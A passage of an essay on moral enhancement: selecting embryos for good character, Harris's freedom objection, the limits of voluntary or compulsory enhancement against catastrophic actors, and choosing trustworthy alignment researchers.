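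Selecting embryos for good character would be harder than selecting for intelligence. The commenter who expects a continuum of abilities is wary of selecting for personality because it is hard to define and measure. Parents might choose a trait without understanding what an extreme version would be like, and some parents or governments would want obedient children. Genetic scores for honesty would also have to rely largely on questionnaires, on which dishonest people can lie, so selection might favor children who are good at seeming honest.

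John Harris objects to moral enhancement because he thinks that it threatens people's freedom to do wrong and that doing right has little value without this freedom. Persson and Savulescu reply that a kind person who would never consider murder is no less free than someone who is tempted to commit it. Their reply is convincing when a treatment gives people better reasons or stronger sympathy, but less so when it would make certain acts impossible.

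The practical objection is harder to answer, because moral enhancement would have to reach almost everyone to prevent a catastrophe that one person could cause. In the earlier example, about ten people would use a weapon that could destroy civilization. If moral enhancement made 90 percent of them harmless, the expected number would fall to one, but there would still be about a 63 percent chance that at least one remained. A voluntary program would probably do worse, since people who want to destroy civilization are unlikely to sign up, and a compulsory program would let a government decide what counted as moral.

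Choosing a few hundred trustworthy alignment researchers would be much easier. An institute could wait until enhanced children had grown up and hire those who had behaved well, as employers try to do now. Their records would be better evidence of trustworthiness than a genetic score, but the people the institute turned away would be just as intelligent and free to work for someone else.
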